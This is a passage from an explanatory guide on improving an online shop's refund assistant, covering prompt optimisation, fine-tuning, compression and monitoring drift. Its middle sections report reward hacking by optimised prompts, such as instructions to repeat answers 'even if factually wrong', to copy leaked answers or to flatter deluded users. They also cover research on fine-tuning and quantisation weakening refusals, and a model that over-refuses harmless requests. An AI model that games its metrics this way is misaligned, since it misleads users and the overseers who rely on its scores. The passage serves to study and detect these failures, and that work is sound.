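The shop can avoid some of these problems by making sure its prompt meets every requirement before optimisation begins. It can then allow each requirement a small margin for noise, except where a single failure is unacceptable, such as revealing another customer's order.

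Constrained decoding would stop the model from writing prose before the JSON, but it might also remove the reasoning that raised the score. Under the second gate, GEPA and TextGrad prompts produced less of this prose and had lower exact match, even with 1,024 tokens. It is probably better to let the model reason in one call and write the JSON in a second.

### Prompts that exploit the metric

An optimiser may also satisfy the metric without doing what people wanted. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, found that TextGrad had changed an instruction to write "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" and had banned words that the original task allowed. Such changes make the output more likely to pass an automatic check but restrict it in ways nobody asked for.

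A model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this kind of change, and 37% of those from Singhal and colleagues' own optimiser. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, and no person checked its verdicts, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. When their optimiser was told to make only minimal changes, the share of its prompts that were flagged fell to 31%. The share that passed all 20 test runs also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%, although the margins of error overlap.

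*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports similar behaviour in live prompt-optimisation loops. Some loops exploited correct labels that had leaked from the environment, and some imitated the judge's phrasing. Fixed checks in code kept the problem under control.

If the model judging the refund assistant's replies tends to score confident ones higher, an optimiser may add "State firmly that the decision follows our policy" to the prompt. The score will rise even if the decisions don't improve, and customers who are wrongly refused will be told so with more certainty.

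### How often the prompt reveals the exploit

Someone can at least read the sentence about firmness. Reinforcement learning stores learned behaviour in the model's weights, where nobody can read it directly. Developers can look for signs of it in the reasoning the model writes before answering, but the model may exploit a flaw without mentioning it.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared the two methods on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring:

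- Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint at a wrong answer, such as a fake piece of marking code. On those questions, the score rewards the hinted answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users ask about delusional beliefs. The score rewards sensible replies to users who are sceptical of AI, but it rewards agreement with users who trust AI.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and must then list possible flaws in its answer. A model grader reads the list, so admitting a flaw can lose points.

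GEPA wrote prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the same model was trained with reinforcement learning for comparison. Many of GEPA's prompts were blunt. One instructed the model to repeat an earlier answer "even if factually wrong". Another instructed it to copy any answer it found in a question's metadata, and scored 0.89 on the flawed metric but 0.39 on a corrected one.

Biddulph and Carroll then measured how often the prompt, or the trained model's reasoning, described the exploit behind a response that exploited a flaw. On all three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking described it more consistently than the reasoning did. The difference was largest in Word Chain, where prompts from optimisers instructed to look for exploits described the exploit for 93% of these responses, and the trained models' reasoning did so for 1%.

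A model judge made these decisions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Reasoning was harder to judge than prompts. For the trained models that hacked most often in Targeted Sycophancy, Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a stronger judge would raise the figure from 45% to about 75%, which would still be lower than the figure for prompts.

The 93% figure is a poor guide to ordinary optimisation because three of the four versions of GEPA in the study told the optimiser to write reward hacks into the prompt. Without that instruction, only one Word Chain run hacked more than 60% of the time, and its prompts described the exploit in 32% of cases. The instruction made almost no difference on Hinted MMLU.

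Biddulph and Carroll also chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning, so its reasoning reveals least about them. For complicated hacks, such as those in coding tasks, they don't expect prompts to reveal more than the model's reasoning does. An optimised prompt also may not mention a fault the model already has. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so an instruction not to would have made little difference.

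### What happened when the offending lines were deleted

Biddulph and Carroll next gave Gemini 3 Pro the optimised prompts and a description of the hack, and had it delete the lines responsible. Scores on the flawed metric fell, while corrected scores rose and hacking became less common. In Word Chain, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the corrected score rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

With a general definition of reward hacking, Gemini reduced the Word Chain rate only to 43%, though on the other two tasks the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. In the Word Chain prompt, it left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. Whoever reviews the shop's prompt should therefore have the full list of requirements and some typical messages.

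Deletion can also leave wording that sustains the behaviour. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt contained an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which was enough to make the model support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph argues in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a blog post on an earlier version of the work, that a person can probably catch such oddities because each run produces a single prompt to inspect.

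Long prompts make that inspection harder, so Biddulph and Carroll tested a way to shorten them. A model divides the prompt into pieces and proposes sets of pieces to remove, and code then scores each shorter version. On all three tasks, prompts could lose more than half their length while keeping at least 95% of their score, and they still described the hack.

Using the score to decide what to cut from a prompt is also dangerous, because it removes whatever the metric doesn't reward. One prompt went from 742 characters to 208 while its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, but it lost the instruction to answer ordinary questions correctly. The refund assistant could lose its privacy rule in the same way.

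Before the real run, the shop can also look for exploits by instructing an optimiser to cheat on the metric, using old cases and no access to payments. If the winning prompt contains "State firmly that the decision follows our policy", the shop needs to fix the judge first.

### Reviewing an optimised prompt before use

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that reliable improvement depends on evidence of quality that is independent of the optimised score. For the refund assistant, a clerk can provide some by reading 50 decisions from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them. The rest of the review has four steps:

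1. Read the changes. Put the old and new prompts side by side and find the failure behind each added line. Look for altered numbers, new bans, unexplained jargon and advice on how to sound. Check for missing lines too.
2. Delete the added lines one at a time. After each deletion, rerun the validation cases, and leave the line out if nothing gets worse beyond the usual noise. Keep each successful deletion in place before trying the next. Otherwise, two lines that do the same job will both look unnecessary, and someone may remove both.
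3. Retest every requirement. Count new failures and repairs for each one, using the same JSON parser as the live system. If several requirements get worse together, look for a shared cause such as missing JSON.
4. Try realistic output limits. Run the prompt at the live limit and at a much higher one, and record how many answers reach each limit. In Han and Kim's HotpotQA test, 90% of answers fitted within 85 tokens under the starting prompt, but GEPA's prompts needed 303 for the same share. A limit that suited the old prompt may be too low for the new one. The code should escalate any answer that is cut off.

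Testing 30 added lines on 150 cases takes 4,500 runs, which is affordable for a short task. But a line that matters to 2% of messages affects only about three of those cases, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the line is unnecessary. The team should write a few extra cases for each such line before deciding whether to delete it, and should not use the test set until the editing is finished.

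## Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt

A reviewer can delete one line of a prompt and rerun the tests, but cannot review a model's weights this way, because no single one of those billions of numbers holds the return period or the privacy rule. There is still good reason to change the weights if the model cannot do the task however clear the prompt is, or if it costs too much to run.

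### What each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on solved cases. For the shop, the input $x$ would be a message with its order record and the rules in force, and the answer $y^*$ would be the JSON that a clerk approved. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

which falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the approved answer. This usually takes thousands of cases. To undo it, the team reloads the old weights, but it can't take out a single lesson. If every training case dates from the 30-day rule, the model may learn to apply 30 days whatever the rules in its prompt say, so the cases should cover several versions of the rules.

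A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, can learn from the same cases. It leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are long, narrow grids of numbers, $r$ is their width, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. A 2,048 by 2,048 grid holds about 4.2 million weights. With $r = 16$, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 in total, or 1.6% as many. The team can undo the change by unloading the adapter.

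Reinforcement learning needs a metric instead of approved answers. GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, has the model attempt each case several times. An attempt with score $r_i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If three of 12 attempts at the late-toaster case score 1 and the rest score 0, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 12 fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the case.

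This method can work with few cases, but it needs many attempts. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) used between 111 and 500 training cases per task and about 36,000 rollouts. If the model learns to exploit a flaw in the metric, that behaviour ends up in the weights, where it is harder to spot than in a prompt. To undo the change, the team unloads the adapter if it trained one, or reloads the old weights if it trained the model's own.

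Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). It needs many typical inputs, but the teacher supplies the answers. In one version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than a label. For example, if the teacher gives "refund" a probability of 0.70 and "escalate" 0.25, the student also learns that the case is doubtful.

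Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used a simpler form of distillation to repair models after removing some of their layers. The original model wrote the training answers. For most skills, code kept only the answers that passed a check, such as being valid JSON. A student model can also pick up its teacher's faults. One teacher, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 51% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Copies repaired with an equal share of each kind of training data, including the teacher's answers to harmful requests, refused 52% to 59%. To undo distillation, the shop would go back to calling the large model.

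Quantisation and pruning shrink a trained model. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so if a group of weights runs from −0.75 to 0.75, the allowed values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.35. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 4. Simple rounding needs no data, though some methods use a sample of text to choose the rounding. Depth pruning removes whole layers, and the model usually needs more training afterwards. The original model cannot be rebuilt from either kind of compressed file, so the team has to keep a copy of it.

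### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that later training can weaken this behaviour even if the new data contains nothing harmful. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that fine-tuning Llama 2 models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, made attacks on the models' safeguards succeed more often. Later research suggests that this happens partly because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that learns to open every reply helpfully may become less likely to open with a refusal.

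More recent measurements show that the damage varies a lot. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained adapters on healthcare, legal and financial data for three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights, then sent them 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama refused none of them even before training. In the other two models, the share of requests they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Gemma also lost 6 to 7 points on a test of truthfulness after healthcare or financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal or financial training.

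An earlier version of Paramkusham's study reported that legal training had raised Llama's non-refusals to 70%. The corrected figure is 10.2%. The scoring code had missed refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model used a curly one.

Mixing safety examples into the training data is one remedy, but the wrong examples can make the problem worse. When Paramkusham added general dialogues that people had rated as good, non-refusals rose by a further 9.6 points on average. The results were also erratic. Three runs of one set-up that differed only in random seed ended at 2%, 15% and 69.5%. The added dialogues probably did harm because most were helpful answers rather than refusals.

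Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, chose their examples by behaviour. They took only cases in which a model refuses a harmful request, and spread them evenly across kinds of harm. They added these to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained an adapter for Llama 2 7B. The table gives harm scores, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe):

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Chosen by behaviour and kind of harm |
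|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Choosing the examples carefully helped most with around 150 of them and made little difference with 1,000. A related selection method cut the score by 41% with 100 examples, which is 0.5% extra data (the paper's abstract gives 0.05%). Adding too many examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

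Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to make refusals sturdier before any later training takes place. They assume that later training will move the model only a limited distance, and they train it to score well at the worst point within that distance. Leaving out a penalty term, they maximise

$$J = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

where $r$ is the safety score of an answer and a smaller $\lambda$ gives bad answers more weight. Compare a model that always scores 0.8 with one that scores 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.8, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the steady model gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.32.

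After further training on school maths, models prepared this way refused more harmful requests than models prepared with GRPO. The two Mistral versions scored 56.2% and 55.5% on the maths, so the difference in refusals wasn't due to one learning less. The method also protected other skills. Two versions of a maths model started at 73.0%, and after training on code, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the version prepared with this method scored 64.5%. Few businesses do their own safety training, so the method is mainly useful to developers who release models.

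A business that fine-tunes a model controls the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that these settings cause much of the forgetting that others had blamed on supervised fine-tuning itself. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task. Taking smaller steps, with fewer examples per step, reduced tool-use accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of the model's earlier abilities.

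The main experiments tracked nine earlier abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get round refusals. On chemistry questions, the settings with the best chemistry score gained 2.2 more points than a balanced choice but lost 7.1 more points on earlier abilities. On bar-exam questions, even the best compromise lost 9.9 points on earlier abilities while gaining 23.3 on the exam questions.

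Most of the average loss came from tests in which the model writes its own answer. These include the refusal tests, so refusals may fall further than the average. A team doesn't need all nine tests to choose its settings, because Joshi and colleagues made the same choices using only three (general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful prompts).

### Compressed models may stop refusing

Teams often check a compressed model's quality and assume that its safety behaviour is intact. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 45 quantised builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In the table, a hidden failure is a build whose refusals fell by at least 10 points while its text quality fell by no more than 2. The figures in the last column come from a model judge.

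| Format | Builds | Hidden failures | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

In the seven AWQ and GPTQ failures, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on Kadadekar's main measure. The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B had the largest fall, even though its text-quality score rose.

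The three 4-bit formats behave very differently, so the number of bits is a poor guide to a format's effects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found the same in a preregistered study of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On one test of how easily refusals fail, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. A 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts written to get round its refusals, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and the Q4_K_M format changed neither of the other two models.

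Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights. These errors had almost no effect on average, so the changes came from the particular pattern of rounding. A team therefore has to compare the original with the exact file it plans to use. It should compare overall rates, because even 8-bit builds changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts while leaving the rate about the same.

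Pruning did more damage, at least in very small models. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Pruning also damaged the skills that a refund assistant needs most. Correct tool calls fell to at most 5% of their original level, and valid JSON to between 4% and 49%.

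Retraining on a million tokens restored tool calls to between 54% and 97% of the original level, although the training data resembled the tests. The effect on refusals depended on the retraining data. With no safety examples, Qwen refused only 6% of harmless requests but also only 50% of unsafe ones, so a team needs to record both rates. Removing weights can strengthen refusals when the pruning targets unsafe behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), this raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%.

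### Optimising prompts and weights together

A team doesn't have to choose between prompts and weights. An early method, BetterTogether, which *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) introduced, optimises the prompts, fine-tunes the weights on the program's successful runs and then optimises the prompts again. Ziems and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and stopped after the weights. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on three tasks, one of which was sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types:

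| Method | Average, all tasks | Bank messages, Llama | Bank messages, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 66.3 | 58.4 | 64.6 |
| Prompts only (MIPROv2) | 70.0 | 59.4 | 65.9 |
| Weights only | 71.2 | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| Prompts, then weights | 73.4 | 63.7 | 69.1 |

The combination gained 7.1 points over the original prompts (the "11%" in the paper's abstract is a relative figure). A likely reason is that better prompts produce more successful attempts, so fewer groups of attempts fail completely and leave the model nothing to learn from. Training the weights alone gained 1.2 points more than prompt optimisation but took about 27 times the processor time (18.7 hours on two high-end processors, compared with 1.4 hours on one).

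Alternating between optimising the prompt and training the weights may work better than doing each once. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, ran GEPA after every six steps of reinforcement learning. They fitted curves to the scores to estimate where each method would level off. The estimates were 25.0% for the combined method and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone on checking claims, 47.4% and 43.0% on predicting the output of code, and 49.2% and 46.4% on maths.

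The combined method also changed the model's original behaviour up to 70% less for the same score, which could help in a changing domain. After training on maths, the model trained only by reinforcement learning learned almost nothing from the claim-checking task, while the model trained with the combined method learned it nearly as well as a fresh model. A smaller change should mean less forgetting, but a team would still have to test refusals directly.

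*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to the code around the model, such as the format of tool results and the rule for when to stop. Alternating this code search with weight training beat training the weights and prompts by 4 to 13 points on search questions, maths and chess puzzles. These scores are inflated because each is the method's best result on the test set. On search questions, changing the code alone matched the best result from weight training with far fewer rollouts. On maths, it did almost nothing until the weights had changed a little. A team should try changing the prompt and code first, since this takes less compute, but a failure there doesn't prove that they are already good enough.

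Prompts and weights optimised together depend on each other. If the shop restored last month's prompt and kept this month's weights, it would be running a pair that nobody had tested.

### Choosing for the refund assistant

The times and costs in this table are rough, and the safety figures come mostly from models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

| | Prompt | Adapter | Full training | Compression |
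|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Tens to hundreds of scored cases | Hundreds of cases with a metric, or thousands with answers | The same, plus tests of earlier abilities | Little or none for quantisation; retraining data for pruning |
| Running cost | The prompt's tokens on every call | Little more than the original model, on a host that accepts adapters | Hosting a separate copy of the model | Less memory, often faster |
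| Speed of change | Minutes by hand, hours with an optimiser | Hours to days | Days or longer | Hours for quantisation, longer for pruning |
| Ease of inspection | People can read it | Tests only | Tests only | Tests against the original |
| Known safety effects | May break unscored requirements or exploit the metric | Non-refusals up 3.3 points on average, 10 at worst | With careful settings, 1 to 10 points of earlier abilities lost | From almost no change to 68 points fewer refusals |

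The refund assistant's developers should keep the model and improve the prompt, because the rules change every quarter and editing a row in a table is quicker than retraining.

Running costs don't justify a smaller model either. Suppose each message uses 3,000 tokens across the two calls and the provider charges £1 per million tokens. At 2,000 messages, the shop's daily bill is £6. Renting a processor at £2 an hour to run its own model would cost £48 a day. Even a free model would save only £6 a day, while losing one percentage point of accuracy would cost £600. A business with a hundred times the traffic could reasonably pay for a smaller model if it were just as accurate.

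An adapter is worth trying if the assistant keeps misreading why customers want to return things, and neither a clearer prompt nor a stronger model helps. The shop would train it on clerks' decisions from several quarters, and each input would include the rules that applied at the time. The shop should add examples of escalation and of refusing to reveal another customer's address, because closed refund cases contain few of either. It also needs its own tests for both behaviours, since public refusal tests mostly cover dangerous content. An adapter works only with the model it was made for, so the shop should keep the training data to train a new one when the provider eventually retires that model.

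## When users, rules and tools change

The shop's customers, rules or order system will probably change long before the provider retires its model. The assistant then makes more mistakes, even though nobody has changed its prompt or model.

### What each change does to the refund assistant

Suppose the assistant decides 95% of plain returns correctly but only 70% of damage claims. If nine messages in ten are plain returns, its overall accuracy is

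$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.925.$$

Then a new courier starts dropping parcels, and damage claims grow to 40% of messages. Overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. The assistant handles each kind of case as accurately as before, but at 2,000 messages a day, its wrong decisions double from 150 to 300.

Suppose the mix is back to normal and the shop cuts the return period from 30 days to 14, a deeper cut than April's. One message in five asks to return unwanted goods that arrived 15 to 30 days ago. A prompt that still contains the 30-day rule approves nearly all of these, about 400 a day. These approvals pass every format check, as in April, but at £30 per wrong decision they cost £12,000 a day.

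A change to a tool may or may not cause an error. If the warehouse renames "get_order" to "fetch_order", or adds a required "region" parameter, the old call returns an error and the code escalates the case. Staff have more cases to handle, but nobody loses money. It is worse if the order system starts giving prices in pence, because the call still works. The kettle's price is now returned as 3400, the assistant proposes a refund of £3,400, and the code approves it because the amount matches the order record.

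### Evidence on changing users

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured the effect of changing users with a method they call LENS. They took English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and grouped them by date, by type of user (early or late, frequent or occasional) and by place. For each comparison, they fine-tuned two copies of a small model with 7 to 14 billion weights, one on prompts like those in the test and the other on prompts from a different period, user type or place. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer.

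| What differed from the test prompts | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average of the middle column. It counts how often the model lost rather than how far its accuracy fell, so a model could lose 73% of comparisons by a narrow margin each time. The rival had newer training data only in the first row, where it won about 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The two copies in that test used data from overlapping months, which probably kept the gap small.

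Seegmiller and Preum also scored how similar the groups of prompts were, with a score near 0 meaning very different prompts. Two random samples scored 0.96. Prompts from different types of user scored 0.61 on average, those from different periods 0.54 and those from different places 0.05. The models lost about twice as often between types of user as between periods, even though the prompts differed slightly less. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does, although the difference between prompts and the losses both rose as the time gap grew.

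These results are most useful to a team that fine-tunes a small model for open-ended conversation. They are of little use for a large model that picks one of three decisions. In that case, the shop can learn more by measuring its own model's accuracy on each kind of message.

### Agents often have the new rule and still get the case wrong

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests rule changes directly. A coding agent builds a customer support agent from a company's documents and internal chats. The company then changes its rules in several stages, and the coding agent has to update the support agent without a list of what changed. In the airline version, more than 10,000 documents contain the rules, which grow from 21 to 32, along with outdated drafts. Some rules take effect on a set date. Code marks a ticket as passed only if the final record is entirely correct.

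In most of the failures across 15,571 conversations, the support agent already had the rule it needed. Sometimes it hadn't asked the customer for the deciding fact, and sometimes it had all the information it needed and still took the wrong action. A model judge helped sort the failures by cause, so the exact split is less certain than the pass rates. Every model had severe problems when the written policy had gaps or when customers corrected themselves midway.

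Agents that used a compiled wiki, a set of organised notes written in advance, also handled rule changes far better than agents that searched the raw documents, and cost half as much to run. This supports keeping the shop's rules in one maintained table. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks from a global payments company, is based on the same problem. It explains that rules are spread over manuals, FAQs and notices, so an agent that finds a relevant rule must still work out whether it is current.

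### How fast tools change, and what it costs

Tools from outside developers change a great deal. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examined 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. By the latest version, developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. In its weekly checks of 1,869 remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. A company's own order system is probably more stable, since many of these servers are small public projects.

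In the experiment, a model rewrote the tools on 123 servers over five rounds while keeping the original functions working. Agents attempted 201 tasks before and after the rewrites, and a model judge scored their attempts from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only 5.3%. These percentages are declines in average score, not increases in the number of failed tasks.

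One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. With the original tools, the agent searched for tickets by city name, got every train between the two cities and earned full marks. The rewritten search tool still accepted city names, but its description now mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up one code for each city and searched only between those two stations. All its calls were valid, but it missed trains from other stations and its score fell to 5.

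This was typical of the three strongest models. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while invalid calls and wrong choices of tool didn't rise significantly. The agents received the current tool descriptions at the start of every task, so outdated instructions can't explain the falls in performance. An agent whose prompt was tuned to the old tools could do worse.

Liu and colleagues also compared current servers with real older versions, and scores were 4% to 12% lower on the older ones. They take this as confirmation, but it runs in the opposite direction from their main test, and the tasks may have suited the current versions better. The comparison does show that agents' performance depends on the server version.

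*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse of that study, in which adding tools did the most harm and removing redundant ones did almost none. Its system, ProEvolve, generates successive versions of an online shop. After ProEvolve added features, GPT-5's success rate rose from 56% to 65%, and after it added shortcuts between existing data, the rate rose to 77%. After it removed tools, the rate fell to 45%, and GPT-5's tool calls per task rose from 8.1 to 20.6 as the model kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Four of the five models did worse after the removals than they had at the start.

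Liu and colleagues moved a deleted tool's essential functions into another tool, whereas ProEvolve could remove an ability altogether. ProEvolve also wrote new tasks for each version, so some of its rises and falls may come from easier or harder tasks. For the shop, the safest reading is that any change to the list of tools, even an addition, calls for a retest.

A low score on changing tasks doesn't by itself show that the changes caused it. In *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents averaged 39.6% across command-line work, software projects and questions about users' changing preferences. Xu and colleagues wrote four or five versions of each command-line task, with different file locations, permissions or commands. Eight models solved 43.6% of individual versions on average, but solved every version of a task only 21.5% of the time. The main results don't compare performance before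 and after a change, so they don't show how much it fell.

If success on each version were independent, a 43.6% success rate would produce five successes in a row less than 2% of the time. The actual figure is 21.5%, so a model that can do one version can often do the others. That figure is more useful than the 43.6% for a shop whose rules change quarterly, because its assistant has to work after every change.

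### Ways to notice a change

No single method detects all of these changes:

| Method | Mix of messages | Rules | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of messages | Detects it, but not whether it does harm | Misses it | Misses it |
| Labelling recent cases | Detects a large effect | Detects it if the clerks know the new rule | Detects common wrong outcomes |
| Alarms on tool errors | Misses it | Misses it | Detects failed calls, but not valid calls with wrong results |

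To compare messages, the shop first sorts them into categories, using code or a small model. It then tests whether this week's shares differ from those of a reference period. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) works through an example with five categories, 3,000 prompts a week and a reference set of 20,000. If the reference shares are $p_i$, this week's shares are $q_i$ and there are $m$ messages, one standard statistic is

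$$G = 2m \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

With two categories and no real change, $G$ exceeds 3.84 about one week in 20. If damage claims rise from 10% to 40% in a sample of 3,000, $G$ is about 1,867. A rise from 10% to 12% still gives 12.6, although it lowers the assistant's accuracy by only half a point. The shop would do better to estimate overall accuracy by weighting its known accuracy on each category by that category's new share, as in the courier example, and raise an alert when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

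Even this calculation assumes that accuracy within each category stays the same. If customers start claiming for a new kind of damage, each category's share of messages may not change. Someone still has to read the messages because, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out, detecting drift doesn't establish its cause or consequences.

Customers' messages also contain names and addresses, which the shop may not want to keep for monitoring. It can store each message's category and a few other features instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports a similar system, which uses only structured summaries of prompts to monitor an application with hundreds of millions of users.

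Comparing customers' new messages with old ones can't reveal the cut to 14 days, because customers may write exactly what they wrote before. In the notation of *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests drift detectors on data from the online retailer Trendyol, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ stays the same while $P(Y \mid X)$, the right answer for a given input, changes. Tracking the assistant's decisions doesn't help either, because with the old rule still in its prompt, it keeps approving as many refunds as before.

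### Labelling a hundred cases a week

People who know the current rules can detect this kind of change. Suppose clerks label 100 random cases a week, which takes five hours at three minutes each, and the shop investigates if the assistant got 14 or more wrong. At the assistant's normal accuracy of 92.5%, chance errors trigger an investigation about once a year. The probability of an investigation in the first week is about 65% after the courier starts dropping parcels and over 99% after the cut to 14 days.

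A lower threshold would detect the courier problem sooner but raise more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring, and notes that a detected fault may come from the prompts, the model, the tools or the policy.

The clerks must choose cases at random from all decisions. If they label only the cases customers complain about, they will miss wrongly approved refunds, since customers rarely complain about those. Even a random sample of 100 will miss most rare problems. If nobody has told the clerks about the new return period, they will mark answers that give the old one as correct.

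Labelling is also too slow to be the only protection against a planned rule change. In the week before the alarm, the assistant would wrongly approve about 2,800 refunds, costing £84,000.

A model judge can help the shop estimate its error rate more precisely from the same number of clerks' labels. Suppose the judge marks 10% of 2,000 decisions as wrong. On the 100 that clerks also labelled, the judge marked nine as wrong and the clerks marked 12, so the shop adds the three-point difference and estimates an error rate of 13%. If the judge usually agrees with the clerks, this estimate varies less from week to week than one based on the 100 labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to question answering, where it significantly reduced the time to an alarm. More accurate judges gave tighter estimates.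 A judge whose prompt still contains the old return period would add very little to the clerks' labels.

### Alarms on tool errors

Code can count failed calls, missing parameters and calls to tools that don't exist. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed parameters, left old field names in the descriptions and added similar-looking tools. Across two benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B got 67 calls wrong that it had got right before the changes. A validator could detect that 65 of them were invalid or incomplete.

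The train-ticket failure would have passed that validator. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested mainly one small model on short tasks, where the usual mistake is a malformed call. Liu and colleagues' strongest models worked on multi-step tasks, and mostly made valid calls but planned them poorly. A team using a strong model should therefore expect error alarms to miss more failures. The team can also count calls per case, which would have revealed GPT-5's retries.

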